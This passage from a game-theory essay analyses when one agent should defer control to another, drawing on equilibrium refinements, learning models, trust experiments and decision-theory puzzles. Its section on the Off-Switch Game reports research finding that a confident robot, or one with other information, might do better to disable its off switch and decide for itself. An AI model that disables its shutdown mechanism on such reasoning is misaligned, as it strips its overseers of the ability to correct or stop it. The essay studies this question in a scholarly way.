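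Govindan and Wilson (2009) make the idea precise in *On Forward Induction*. For a given outcome, they call a strategy relevant if, in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome, it is a best reply at every information set it doesn't rule out. Roughly, the outcome satisfies forward induction if players can support it while believing, at every information set that relevant strategies could reach, that only relevant strategies were played. Stopping immediately fails this test in Reny's game because a strategy that goes on and then takes 0 instead of 3 is never relevant. Keeping control fails in version B for a similar reason.

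Both replies favour the good outcome in Reny's game, but they rest on different assumptions about what went wrong. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that backward induction makes sense if unexpected moves are mistakes, and forward induction if they are deliberate attempts to influence others. The rules of a game don't determine which kind of move it is. Van Damme warns that the conditions theorists have proposed for a satisfactory equilibrium can easily conflict, and he expects the search for a universal concept to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rise of epistemic game theory in the 1980s partly to dissatisfaction with refinements that relied on intuitive judgements about rational play. Theorists in that field explicitly state the players' beliefs about one another, including the possibility that some players are irrational.

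The first agent also has to decide how far to trust the second agent's rationality, without having seen it make a surprising move. Rosenthal asked people what sure sum they would value equally with passing the decision to a second player, who would then choose between nothing for both players and a million dollars for the first player with one dollar for the second. Even when he described the second player as a very sensible stranger, the answer was always less than a million, which makes sense only if people saw some risk that the stranger would turn down the dollar. But under all three refinements, the first agent in Game 1 would defer even if keeping control were worth 0.999999, because the chance that the second agent acts badly is zero in the limit.

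## When does deferral survive if agents keep making mistakes and learn from experience?

Trembling-hand perfection tests an equilibrium against mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. But people keep making mistakes, probably more often when little is at stake, and they tend to learn what works by trying it. Neither persistent mistakes nor learning reliably restores deferral, and under some payoffs both help prevent it.

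### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with a statistical rule, under which an agent is more likely to choose an action the more it expects to gain from it. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent follows such a rule and correctly expects the others to do the same. The usual version is the logit rule, which gives the probability of choosing one of two actions as

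1 / (1 + exp(−λx)),

where x is how much more the action pays on average than the alternative, and λ is the precision of choice. When λ is 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as λ grows the rule approaches a best reply. With λ = 40, an agent picks the better action 98% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more, but only 60% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more. The value of λ has no meaning apart from the payoff scale. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

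Suppose the second agent in the two-step game has to plan before it knows whether it will get control, like the junior engineer who leaves sealed instructions. Planning to act well raises its expected payoff by q(g − b), so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λq(g − b))).

The first agent gains b + p(g − b) − s by deferring, so

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[b + p(g − b) − s])).

An equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations. With s = 0.7, b = 0, g = 1 and λ = 40 there are three. (These numbers are a fresh calculation, not McKelvey and Palfrey's.)

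| | Probability of deferral (q) | Probability that the second agent acts well (p) | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed state | 0.0004 | 0.504 | 0.70 |
| Tipping point | 0.008 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Deferral | above 0.9999 | almost 1 | 1.00 |

In the collapsed state, the second agent gains only 0.0004 by planning to act well, so it chooses almost at random between acting well and acting badly. Deferring to such an agent leaves the first agent about 0.2 worse off, so it defers only by mistake, about four times in 10,000. The second agent's small gain comes from these rare mistakes.

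In the previous section, mistakes this rare were enough to remove the collapse. Here they still give the second agent a reason to act well, but one too weak to have much effect. Greater precision doesn't help, because as λ rises, the first agent's mistakes become rare faster than the second agent becomes sensitive to them, so λq goes to zero and p goes to 1/2. Less precise agents do better. With λ = 30, the collapsed state doesn't exist, because the first agent hands over control by mistake often enough to give the second a strong enough reason to plan to act well.

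Game 1 has no collapsed state of this kind at any precision. Under the logit rule, an indifferent agent acts well half the time, so deferring to it yields 1/2 on average, the same as keeping control. The collapse can happen only if s is above the midpoint between b and g, so that an agent choosing at random isn't worth trusting.

If the second agent chooses only when called on, the factor q drops out of its equation. It then compares 1 with 0 and acts well almost every time, so the first agent defers. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) developed this version for game trees in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. Goeree and colleagues describe how to solve it backwards. The last agent follows the logit rule, its choice probabilities determine the value of each earlier action, and the same steps repeat back to the first move. Since every action has some probability, play reaches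 each node some of the time, and there is no need to assume beliefs about unreached nodes. As λ goes to infinity, the solutions approach sequential equilibria.

So it matters a lot whether the second agent plans in advance or decides on the spot, even though the strategies and payoffs are the same either way. Many game theorists hold that such differences in presentation shouldn't affect play. McKelvey and Palfrey acknowledge that their model violates this principle, and report that it matches some experimental findings by Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in this way.

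Critics have objected that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the theorist can freely choose the form of the errors. Goeree and colleagues answer that the standard assumption, that the errors for all actions are independent and come from the same distribution, removes this freedom. The calculation above also relies on that assumption, because it makes an indifferent agent choose each action half the time. If indifferent agents were inclined to act well, the collapsed state might not exist.

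### Learning by trial and error

An agent that can't work out a best reply might still drift towards strategies that have paid well. Biologists model this with the replicator dynamics, in which the share of a population using a strategy grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's average. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) also derives these equations from a model of people who judge their results against an aspiration level, so the equations can describe learning as well as breeding.

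Picture a large population of first agents and another of second agents, paired at random to play Game 1 again and again. Now q is the share of first agents who defer, and p is the share of second agents who act well when they get control. The shares change at the rates

p' = qp(1 − p)

q' = q(1 − q)(p − 1/2).

In the first equation, acting well always spreads among second agents, but more slowly when fewer first agents defer. In the second, deferral spreads if more than half of the second agents act well and shrinks otherwise. If p starts below 1/2, the outcome therefore depends on whether enough second agents learn to act well before first agents learn not to ask them.

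We can work out who wins (again by a fresh calculation). Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dq/dp = (1 − q)(p − 1/2) / [p(1 − p)].

Dividing both sides by 1 − q and integrating gives

−ln(1 − q) = −½ ln[p(1 − p)] + constant,

which means that (1 − q)/√(p(1 − p)) never changes. As p rises towards 1/2, the square root rises towards its maximum of 1/2, and the share of first agents who keep control has to rise in proportion. If that share would reach 1 by the time p reaches 1/2, deferral dies out. This happens when

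1 − q ≥ 2√(p(1 − p)).

Suppose p starts at 0.1 and q at 0.3. The constant is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so the share keeping control reaches 1 when the square root is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At that point p is only about 0.24. Second agents were learning to act well, but they stop learning because first agents no longer give them control. First agents are now right to distrust them, and the populations have settled in one of the bad Nash equilibria.

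If half of the first agents defer at the start instead, with p still 0.1, the share who defer falls to one in six. By then half of the second agents act well, and deferral recovers until all the first agents defer. Someone looking at the data during the decline would have trouble distinguishing the two cases.

| Share of second agents acting well at the start | Deferral dies out if the share deferring at the start is at most |
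|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 |

### Drift in choices that seldom matter

In these equations, a strategy that has nearly died out stays rare unless it becomes advantageous. Real populations keep receiving newcomers and people who misunderstand the situation. Gale and colleagues added this kind of noise to a game whose equations have the same form as those of Game 1. In their game, a proposer can offer an even split, which gives each player 2, or make a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The players' interests conflict here, but offering an even split is like keeping control because it leaves the responder nothing to decide. A low offer earns the proposer more on average than an even split only if more than two thirds of responders would accept it.

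When a small share of each population chooses at random, half one way and half the other, the random proposers make some low offers, from which responders learn to accept. The random responders pull their own population towards an even mixture of accepting and refusing. Gale and colleagues show that the result depends on the ratio between the two noise levels. If responders are less than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as noisy as proposers, the only stable state is near the subgame-perfect equilibrium, with low offers that responders accept. Above that ratio, a second stable state appears, in which almost every proposer offers the even split and between 50% and 59% of responders would accept a low offer. This second state survives even when both kinds of noise are tiny, as long as the ratio stays above the threshold.

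Gale and colleagues suggest that responders are so much noisier because people attend to a choice in proportion to how much depends on it. When nearly every offer is an even split, a responder's policy on low offers has little effect, so responders are careless about it. Gale and colleagues modelled this by letting the noise in each population fall as its stakes rise, and the second state remained stable for suitable settings. Something similar happened under the logit rule, where a second agent that almost never got control did little planning.

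Gale and colleagues also simulated the full ultimatum game, with 40 units to divide and offers from 1 to 40. When noise depended on the stakes and every strategy started out equally common, proposers ended up offering 9, although the subgame-perfect offer is 1. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a two-offer game explains such results well only if one relates it explicitly to the full game, which contains one minigame for each imperfect equilibrium.

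Drift can also lead out of a collapse. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, a low offer would be worth the risk against a responder choosing at random, and Gale and colleagues find that the second stable state then disappears at every ratio of noise levels. The same is true of Game 1. When deferral has died out with p at 0.24, newcomers who choose at random push p back towards 1/2. A few first agents still defer by mistake, so second agents do better by acting well, which takes p past 1/2, and deferral recovers. But with s = 0.7, drift towards 1/2 leaves p below the level first agents require to defer. By Gale and colleagues' method, the collapse in that game lasts if second agents are more than about 12 times as noisy as first agents.

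These results assume that careless agents are equally likely to choose either option. Gale and colleagues note that if most careless agents refuse low offers, the imperfect outcome can return even when an accepted low offer is worth 5. By the same logic, Game 1 could stay collapsed if careless second agents mostly acted badly. The result also requires gradual learning. If every responder immediately switched to whichever option had a slightly higher payoff, drift could not build up. Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to eventually move the population into the subgame-perfect state, but they think this would take too long to matter in experiments.

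### Beliefs that experience never corrects

In the replicator equations, first agents respond to the true value of p, however few of them defer, but a single agent that always keeps control cannot learn this value. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium for this situation. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, which must be correct along the path of play but can be wrong about what would happen elsewhere, so repeated play never produces an observation that contradicts them.

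Suppose the second agent in Game 1 would certainly act well, but the first believes it would do so only one time in ten. The first agent keeps control and gets 1/2. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the first agent would get 1 by deferring, but it is a self-confirming equilibrium, because the first agent gets what it expected. Deferral fails here because of the first agent's mistaken belief, not the second agent's incentives. The refinements in the previous section make the second agent plan to act well, but this doesn't help if the first agent doesn't know about the plan.

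Misplaced trust is easier to correct than misplaced distrust. A first agent that overestimates its colleague defers, sees the machine wrecked and revises its opinion. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, draw a similar contrast. A government that adopts a policy because of a mistaken belief soon gets evidence against that belief. But an undesirable self-confirming equilibrium may last forever, because acting on the mistaken belief that sustains it never produces such evidence. Agents escape only if they experiment enough with actions that look like bad ideas.

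An agent may also defer because it knows the other agent's payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, assume that players expect each other to maximise known payoffs until somebody departs from expected play. In Game 1, the first agent can then work out that its colleague prefers 1 to 0, so it defers. Like Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium, their concept doesn't require a player to act optimally at nodes that the player's own strategy rules out. Their reason is that a surprising move may mean that the player's payoffs aren't what everyone assumed. The collapse can therefore still happen in games like Reny's.

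Without knowledge of payoffs, everything depends on how much agents experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) considers long-lived, patient agents who start with false beliefs and try things out while they are young, since what they learn will be useful for the rest of their lives. When a game has at most two moves in a row, the equilibrium concept in that paper implies subgame perfection, so a patient first agent in Game 1 would test its colleague and learn to defer. With three moves in a row, false beliefs can last. In the paper's example, three players take turns to drop out or pass:

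| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 drops out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 drops out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would drop out, so player 2 would drop out first. Player 1 knows this and drops out at once. Player 1 is right to distrust player 2, and any amount of testing would confirm it. Only player 2 could discover the mistake, but it hardly ever gets a turn and would wait a long time to use what it learned. The value of experimenting therefore collapses, as the second agent's incentive did in Game 1.

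### A second agent that errs but knows more

So far, acting well has meant the same thing every time, but an agent often defers because the other agent knows something about which action is best. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this case with a robot as the first agent and a human as the second. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce what it intends and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so this is a common-payoff game.

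A rational human lets the robot proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the robot the better of the payoffs from acting and stopping, so on average it is worth at least as much as either. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could have either sign, even if the robot is 99% sure its action is good.

To see what human error does, suppose that U is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and that an error means making the wrong choice:

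| Robot's choice | Payoff if U = 1 | Payoff if U = −1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Defers to a human who errs 2 times in 10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Defers to a human who errs 4 times in 10 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Deferring is worth 0.7 minus the other agent's error rate, so it stops being better than acting directly when that rate reaches 0.3, which is also the chance that the robot would be wrong if it simply acted. If allowing a bad action is as harmful as blocking a good one, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

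Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and lets the robot proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). This is the logit rule again, with β equal to 1/λ. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that deferring beats the robot's best alternative by

σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

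More uncertainty about U gives the robot more reason to defer, provided the human's choices depend on U. If they don't, the human's veto is no more useful than a random event that disables the robot. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

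Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants makes worse choices, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. This counts against making a robot very unsure of itself just to secure its deference. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

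Later papers have relaxed the assumptions about beliefs and errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) instead reduces the problem to two probabilities, much as in the table above: the chance that the human prefers the action to the off switch, and the chance that the human acts rationally. The paper presents this as the first example in a wider framework for games with several agents. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the order of events so that a human with limited rationality sends a message about her preferences in some underlying decision, which the robot has to interpret.

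Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the human's error rate as given, so the robot's distrust doesn't make her worse at deciding. Suppose instead that the human knows U but must settle on an answer before learning whether the robot will ask. In the example with U equal to 1 or −1, a correct answer then gains her q, and the robot gains from deferring only if she is right more than 70% of the time. This model has the same logit equations as the start of the section, with s = 0.7, b = 0 and g = 1, except that the robot can also switch itself off, which hardly affects the result. At λ = 40 it has the same collapsed state, in which the robot asks about four times in 10,000 and the human is right 50.4% of the time. Her better information is then hardly used, although she would nearly always answer correctly if she waited until the robot asked.

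## Do people defer to someone who could act badly for no gain?

Rosenthal's question about a sensible stranger and a million dollars was hypothetical. In the same 1981 paper, he conjectured that people's willingness to rely on another player's self-interest depends on how much is at stake and on what they know about that player. Economists have since tested both parts in the laboratory with real payments. In each experiment, a first player either keeps control and takes a safe sum or defers to a second player, who can act badly only by giving up some of their own earnings.

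The players earn different amounts, so these aren't common-payoff games. But once the first player has deferred, the choice that pays the second player more also pays the first player more.

### A small gain against a large loss

Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, ran several versions of the game. In one, the first player got $9.75 and the second player got $3 if the first kept control. If the first player deferred, the first got $10 and the second got $5 when the second acted well, but they got $3 and $4.75 when the second acted badly. The second player could therefore cost the first player $7 by giving up 25 cents.

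The first player stood to gain 25 cents or lose $6.75 by deferring. Deferring therefore pays on average only if the probability that the second player acts well is above (9.75 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 0.964, which is about 27 times in 28. Of the 35 first players, 66% kept control. Two of the 12 who deferred were paired with a second player who acted badly.

Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2013), in *Learning, Words and Actions*, report that nobody acted badly in any of the other versions. Overall, 97.8% of the second players who got control acted well. Yet an average of 54.5% of first players kept control, with the share ranging from 20% to 80% across versions. Judging by the second players who got control, much of this caution was unnecessary.

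Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested three versions of the game with different stakes, each with 25 pairs who played once. In the first, second players lost a substantial part of their earnings if they acted badly. 16% of first players kept control, and no second player who got control acted badly. The second version reduced that loss to 2 cents without changing the first player's payoffs, and the share of first players who kept control rose to 52%.

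The third version multiplied the payoffs by five, except that acting badly still cost the second player only 2 cents. In this version, 80% of first players kept control. The table compares the two versions with a 2-cent loss to Beard and Beil's game and to a Japanese version that Beard, Beil and Mataga ran in 2001 with 34 pairs. Each payoff cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| Game | Control kept | Second acts badly | Second acts well | Break-even probability | First players who kept control | Second players who acted badly after a deferral |
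|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil (dollars) | 9.75, 3 | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 | 0.964 | 66% | 2 of 12 |
| Japanese version (yen) | 1450, 450 | 450, 700 | 1500, 750 | 0.952 | 79% | 1 of 7 |
| Goeree and Holt, low stakes (cents) | 80, 50 | 20, 68 | 90, 70 | 0.857 | 52% | 3 of 12 |
| Goeree and Holt, high stakes (cents) | 400, 250 | 100, 348 | 450, 350 | 0.857 | 80% | 1 of 5 |

The break-even probability is the same in both of Goeree and Holt's games, so it can't explain why more people kept control when the stakes were higher. In the higher-stakes game, a first player who deferred risked $3 rather than 60 cents, while the second player's incentive to act well was just as weak. The logit rule from the previous section predicts such an increase if first players already thought deferring was the worse bet, because people choose more consistently when more depends on the choice. But the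 increase was from 13 people out of 25 to 20 out of 25, so its size is uncertain.

### Was the distrust justified?

In all four games in the table, the rate at which second players acted well was below the break-even probability. But these rates come from only 36 second players and leave out everyone whose partner kept control.

Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn asked both players to choose in every round, to see what second players would have done even when their partner did not defer. Second players chose without knowing whether their partner had deferred. The experiment used Beard and Beil's payoffs, in euros, with 30 first players and 30 second players. Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and one randomly drawn round determined their earnings. After each round, players learned only their own payoff.

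Second players chose to act badly 19% of the time. At that rate, deferring earns the first player about €8.65 on average (3 + 0.807 × 7), compared with €9.75 for keeping control. First players kept control 51% of the time, so about half of their decisions were too trusting if they cared only about their own earnings.

The first players may also have cared about the second player, who got €3 if the first kept control and at least €4.75 if the first deferred. If a first player wants to maximise the pair's total earnings, keeping control yields €12.75, while deferring yields €15 if the second player acts well and €7.75 if the second acts badly. The break-even probability of the second player acting well then falls to 5/7.25, or 0.69. Second players actually acted well 81% of the time, so deferring was worthwhile for a first player with this goal.

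First players became more trusting with experience. Only 23% deferred in the first round, but an average of 52% did over the next nine. Second players hardly changed, acting well 80% of the time in the first round and 81% afterwards. Pairs reached the best outcome in 23% of first rounds and 43% of later rounds. But first players also deferred to someone who acted badly in 9% of later rounds, which had not happened in the first.

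Early experience may explain why people learned to defer, even though deferring loses money on average. The seven first players who deferred in the first round all met a partner who acted well, and Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn find that first players deferred more over time if deferring had paid off for them before. Those who kept control got €9.75 and learned nothing about their partners, so they had no new reason to distrust them.

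### Promises and track records

Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn tested the other part of Rosenthal's conjecture, about what players know about each other, with two further groups of 30 pairs. In one group, the second player first sent one of three fixed messages, either promising to act well, announcing a bad choice or leaving both options open. In the other group, the first player saw every choice the second player had made in earlier rounds.

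| What the first player knew | First player deferred | Second player acted well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this partner | 49% | 81% |
| Partner promised to act well | 72% | 90% |
| Partner announced a bad choice | 17% | 39% |
| Partner left both options open | 22% | 57% |
| Partner had always acted well | 78% | 94% |
| Partner had acted badly at least once | 32% | 69% |

A promise is less credible here than in Game 1, where a successful lie would hurt the second player too. The second player gets at least €4.75 if the first defers and €3 otherwise, so even someone who intends to act badly gains by promising to act well. About three quarters of messages were promises, and second players kept 90% of them, less than the 96.4% needed for deferring to break even. In rounds two to ten, first players who deferred after a promise earned €9.39 on average, less than the safe €9.75.

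Track records were slightly more useful. First players who deferred to a partner with a perfect record earned €9.82 on average, so deferring beat keeping control, but only by 7 cents. The partner chose badly in only three of these 115 deferrals, and two more bad choices would have made deferring the worse option.

Neither messages nor visible records made second players behave better. They acted well 80% of the time when they could send messages, 82% when first players could see their records, and 81% when neither was possible. Yet from the second round on, second players who acted well earned €4.61 on average if their record was perfect and €3.69 if it wasn't. That 92-cent difference is nearly four times the 25 cents that a second player loses directly by acting badly after a deferral.

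Pairs reached the best outcome 41% of the time in the original group, 53% with messages, and 47% with track records, but neither increase was statistically significant. The information mainly helped first players decide which partners to trust.

### Why would anyone act badly for no gain?

One possible reason for acting badly is that people dislike earning less than others. In Beard and Beil's game, if the second player acts well, they get $5 and the first player gets $10. If they act badly, they get $4.75 and the first player gets $3. If the second player minds each dollar they are behind as much as losing 6 cents, the good outcome is worth $5 − $0.30 = $4.70 to them, which is less than $4.75. So a very mild dislike of being behind could explain why second players act badly.

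Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2014), in *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?*, tested this explanation by making both players' payoffs equal in the best outcome. Second players still often acted badly, and this held after allowing for learning through repetition. They conclude that dislike of inequality explains neither the second players' behaviour nor the first players' fear of it. The result held in both France and Poland.

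Resentment is another possible motive. It matters in another game Goeree and Holt studied, in which the first player's risky choice reduced the second player's earnings, as entry does in the market-entry game. When retaliation cost 2 cents, about half of the second players who could retaliate did so. When it cost 40 cents, 88% of first players took the risk and met no retaliation. But in the deferral games, deferring benefits the second player, who therefore has little to resent.

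Carelessness fits better, since so little depends on the choice. But the simplest models of trembles, in which everyone slips equally often, don't fit the results. In Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's original group, second players with a perfect record acted well 92% of the time from the second round on, compared with only 67% for the others. The bad choices came disproportionately from particular people. The experiments don't show whether those people were confused, bored or curious about what would happen.

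Doubt about the second player explains much of why first players decline to defer. In Goeree and Holt's low-stakes games, far more first players kept control when the second player would lose only 2 cents by acting badly, even though the first player's own payoffs were the same. First players also responded strongly to promises and track records, which affect only what they expect the second player to do.

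Ordinary caution about money barely raises the break-even probability in Beard and Beil's game. If the first player values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the probability rises from 0.964 to 0.972.

Some people may also avoid deferring because they would hate being let down by another person, apart from losing the money. This could explain part of the caution in Beard and Beil's other versions, where every second player who got control acted well. To separate this motive from doubt about the second player, an experimenter could tell first players the exact chance of a bad result and compare how often they defer to a person and to a random device. Neither Goeree and Holt nor Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn did this, so their results don't rule out a fear of being let down. But in Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's game, keeping control was already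 the better bet, so we don't need that fear to explain why people did it.

### Do second players lose their motivation?

These experiments test distrust more directly than lack of motivation, because second players have a small stake and an experimenter asks them to choose. In Beard and Beil's game, second players also know they have control, so they are choosing between $5 and $4.75.

Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's version is closer to the collapse argument because second players choose before they know whether their choice will count, like the junior engineer who leaves sealed instructions. Acting well therefore raises a second player's expected payoff for the round by 25 cents times the probability that the first player defers. This gain was about 6 cents in the first round of the original group, when 23% of first players deferred, and about 13 cents on average in later rounds. If the size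 of the gain mattered much over this range, second players should have acted well more often as deferral became more common, but the share who acted well stayed at about 80%.

That is some evidence against a gradual loss of motivation, but deferral never became rare enough to test the collapse. Acting well also took no preparation, since second players only had to pick one of two options. A closer test would require them to prepare for a decision they almost never get to make.

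## Why would a single agent be built as a chain of deferring agents?

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, the first and second agents are parts of a single decision-maker, rather than separate decision-makers as in the cases so far. Taylor splits it up so that it can choose among three or more actions. The split is the last step in solving a problem that looks much easier, choosing the larger of two sums of money.

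### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It is a deterministic program that knows its own code, so it can work out in advance what it will do. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5 bill.

Evidential evaluation rates an action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. The probability of a payoff given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent knows it won't take the 10, both probabilities are 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that any agent that knows its own behaviour has this problem whenever it considers an action it won't take.

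To compare the bills, the agent still needs some number for the 10, and its beliefs don't favour one number over another. If its program happens to supply a number below 5, the agent takes the 5. Its prediction about itself is then correct, and it never observes anything that counts against the low estimate.

A first agent that always keeps control can get stuck in a similar way, as in the self-confirming equilibria described earlier. But that agent has a false belief about its colleague, and deferring once would correct it. The agent that takes the 5 differs because there is no correct value to compare its estimate with.

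Agents that reason by proof have the same trouble. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof that the 5 bill would bring more than the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0", it would take the 5, and the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an if-statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the 5.

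### Would a little doubt help?

The division by zero disappears if the agent gives a small probability to taking the $10, but the agent can still choose badly based on the resulting estimate. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an agent that would take the better action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If repairing the damage costs $8, the agent expects to end up with $2 conditional on taking the $10, so it takes the $5. The estimate is correct, but it subtracts the repair cost from the value of the bill.

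Another remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns the results from experience. Demski and Garrabrant think this often works, but an action may have different results when it is a rare exception than when it is a habit. In their example, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The applicant could therefore learn from these experiments that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer would turn away a habitual thief.

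### Causal evaluation takes the 10

Causal evaluation always gives a defined answer in the 5-and-10 problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe the usual method, which represents the world as a graph of causes and effects. To evaluate an action, the agent finds the node for its own choice, cuts the links from that node's causes, sets the node to the action and works out the effects. Setting the node to "take the 10" yields 10 dollars, even if the agent was certain it would take the 5.

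Taylor points out that causal evaluation also avoids an infinite loop. To evaluate actions evidentially, an ideal agent would have to construct every possible world and then condition on its action. Each of those worlds contains a running copy of the agent, which must also construct every possible world. Under causal evaluation, the agent intervenes on its action, which overrides whatever the copy would have chosen, so it can leave the copy out of its calculation.

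But a deterministic agent could take the other bill only if a law of physics failed, and Taylor notes that this failure could matter for reasons unrelated to the money. Causal evaluation also does badly when an agent faces an exact copy of itself, because it leads both to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section.

Evidential evaluation has costly failures too. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest blackmailer knows whether the scandal is real and can perfectly predict whether the investor would pay. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor won't pay. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential evaluation recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether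 there is a scandal, so the investor just loses $100 million.

These examples don't settle which kind of evaluation is better. Taylor only wanted to find a version of evidential evaluation that always takes the 10.

### Reflective oracles

Taylor's solution adapts an earlier device for programs that reason about one another. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by giving programs access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do. Each question names a program that always returns 0 or 1, and a threshold t. The program may itself consult the oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

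- If the program returns 1 with probability above t, the oracle is certain to answer "yes".
- If the program returns 1 with probability below t, the oracle is certain to answer "no".

If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Without this freedom, some questions to the oracle would lead to a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own chance of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, the program returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "no", which is a contradiction. If r is below 1/2, the opposite contradiction follows. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because the program's chance of returning 1 is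 then exactly at the threshold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues report that at least one is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce better and better approximations to it, though nobody can tell how good the current approximation is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related oracle for agents that learn about a world containing other learners of the same kind.

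Fallenstein and colleagues use their oracle to build agents that evaluate actions causally. To choose between actions 0 and 1, an agent refers the oracle to a test program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the two actions would cause. On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent therefore asks whether the test program's chance of returning 1 is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the oracle says "yes" and action 0 if it says "no".

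When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational-number payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a foundation for game theory that treats players as ordinary parts of their environment.

The collapsed equilibria of Game 1 are Nash equilibria, so some reflective oracles produce them. Suppose the second agent chooses without knowing whether the first has deferred. Deferring gains the first agent p − 1/2, so its test program returns 1 with probability p/2 + 1/4. Acting well gains the second agent q, so its test program returns 1 with probability (1 + q)/2. Now take an oracle that always answers "no" to the first agent and answers "yes" to the second with probability 0.3:

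| | Chance that the test program returns 1 | Answers the conditions allow | This oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.4 | only "no" | always "no" |
| Second agent | 0.5 | any | "yes" with probability 0.3 |

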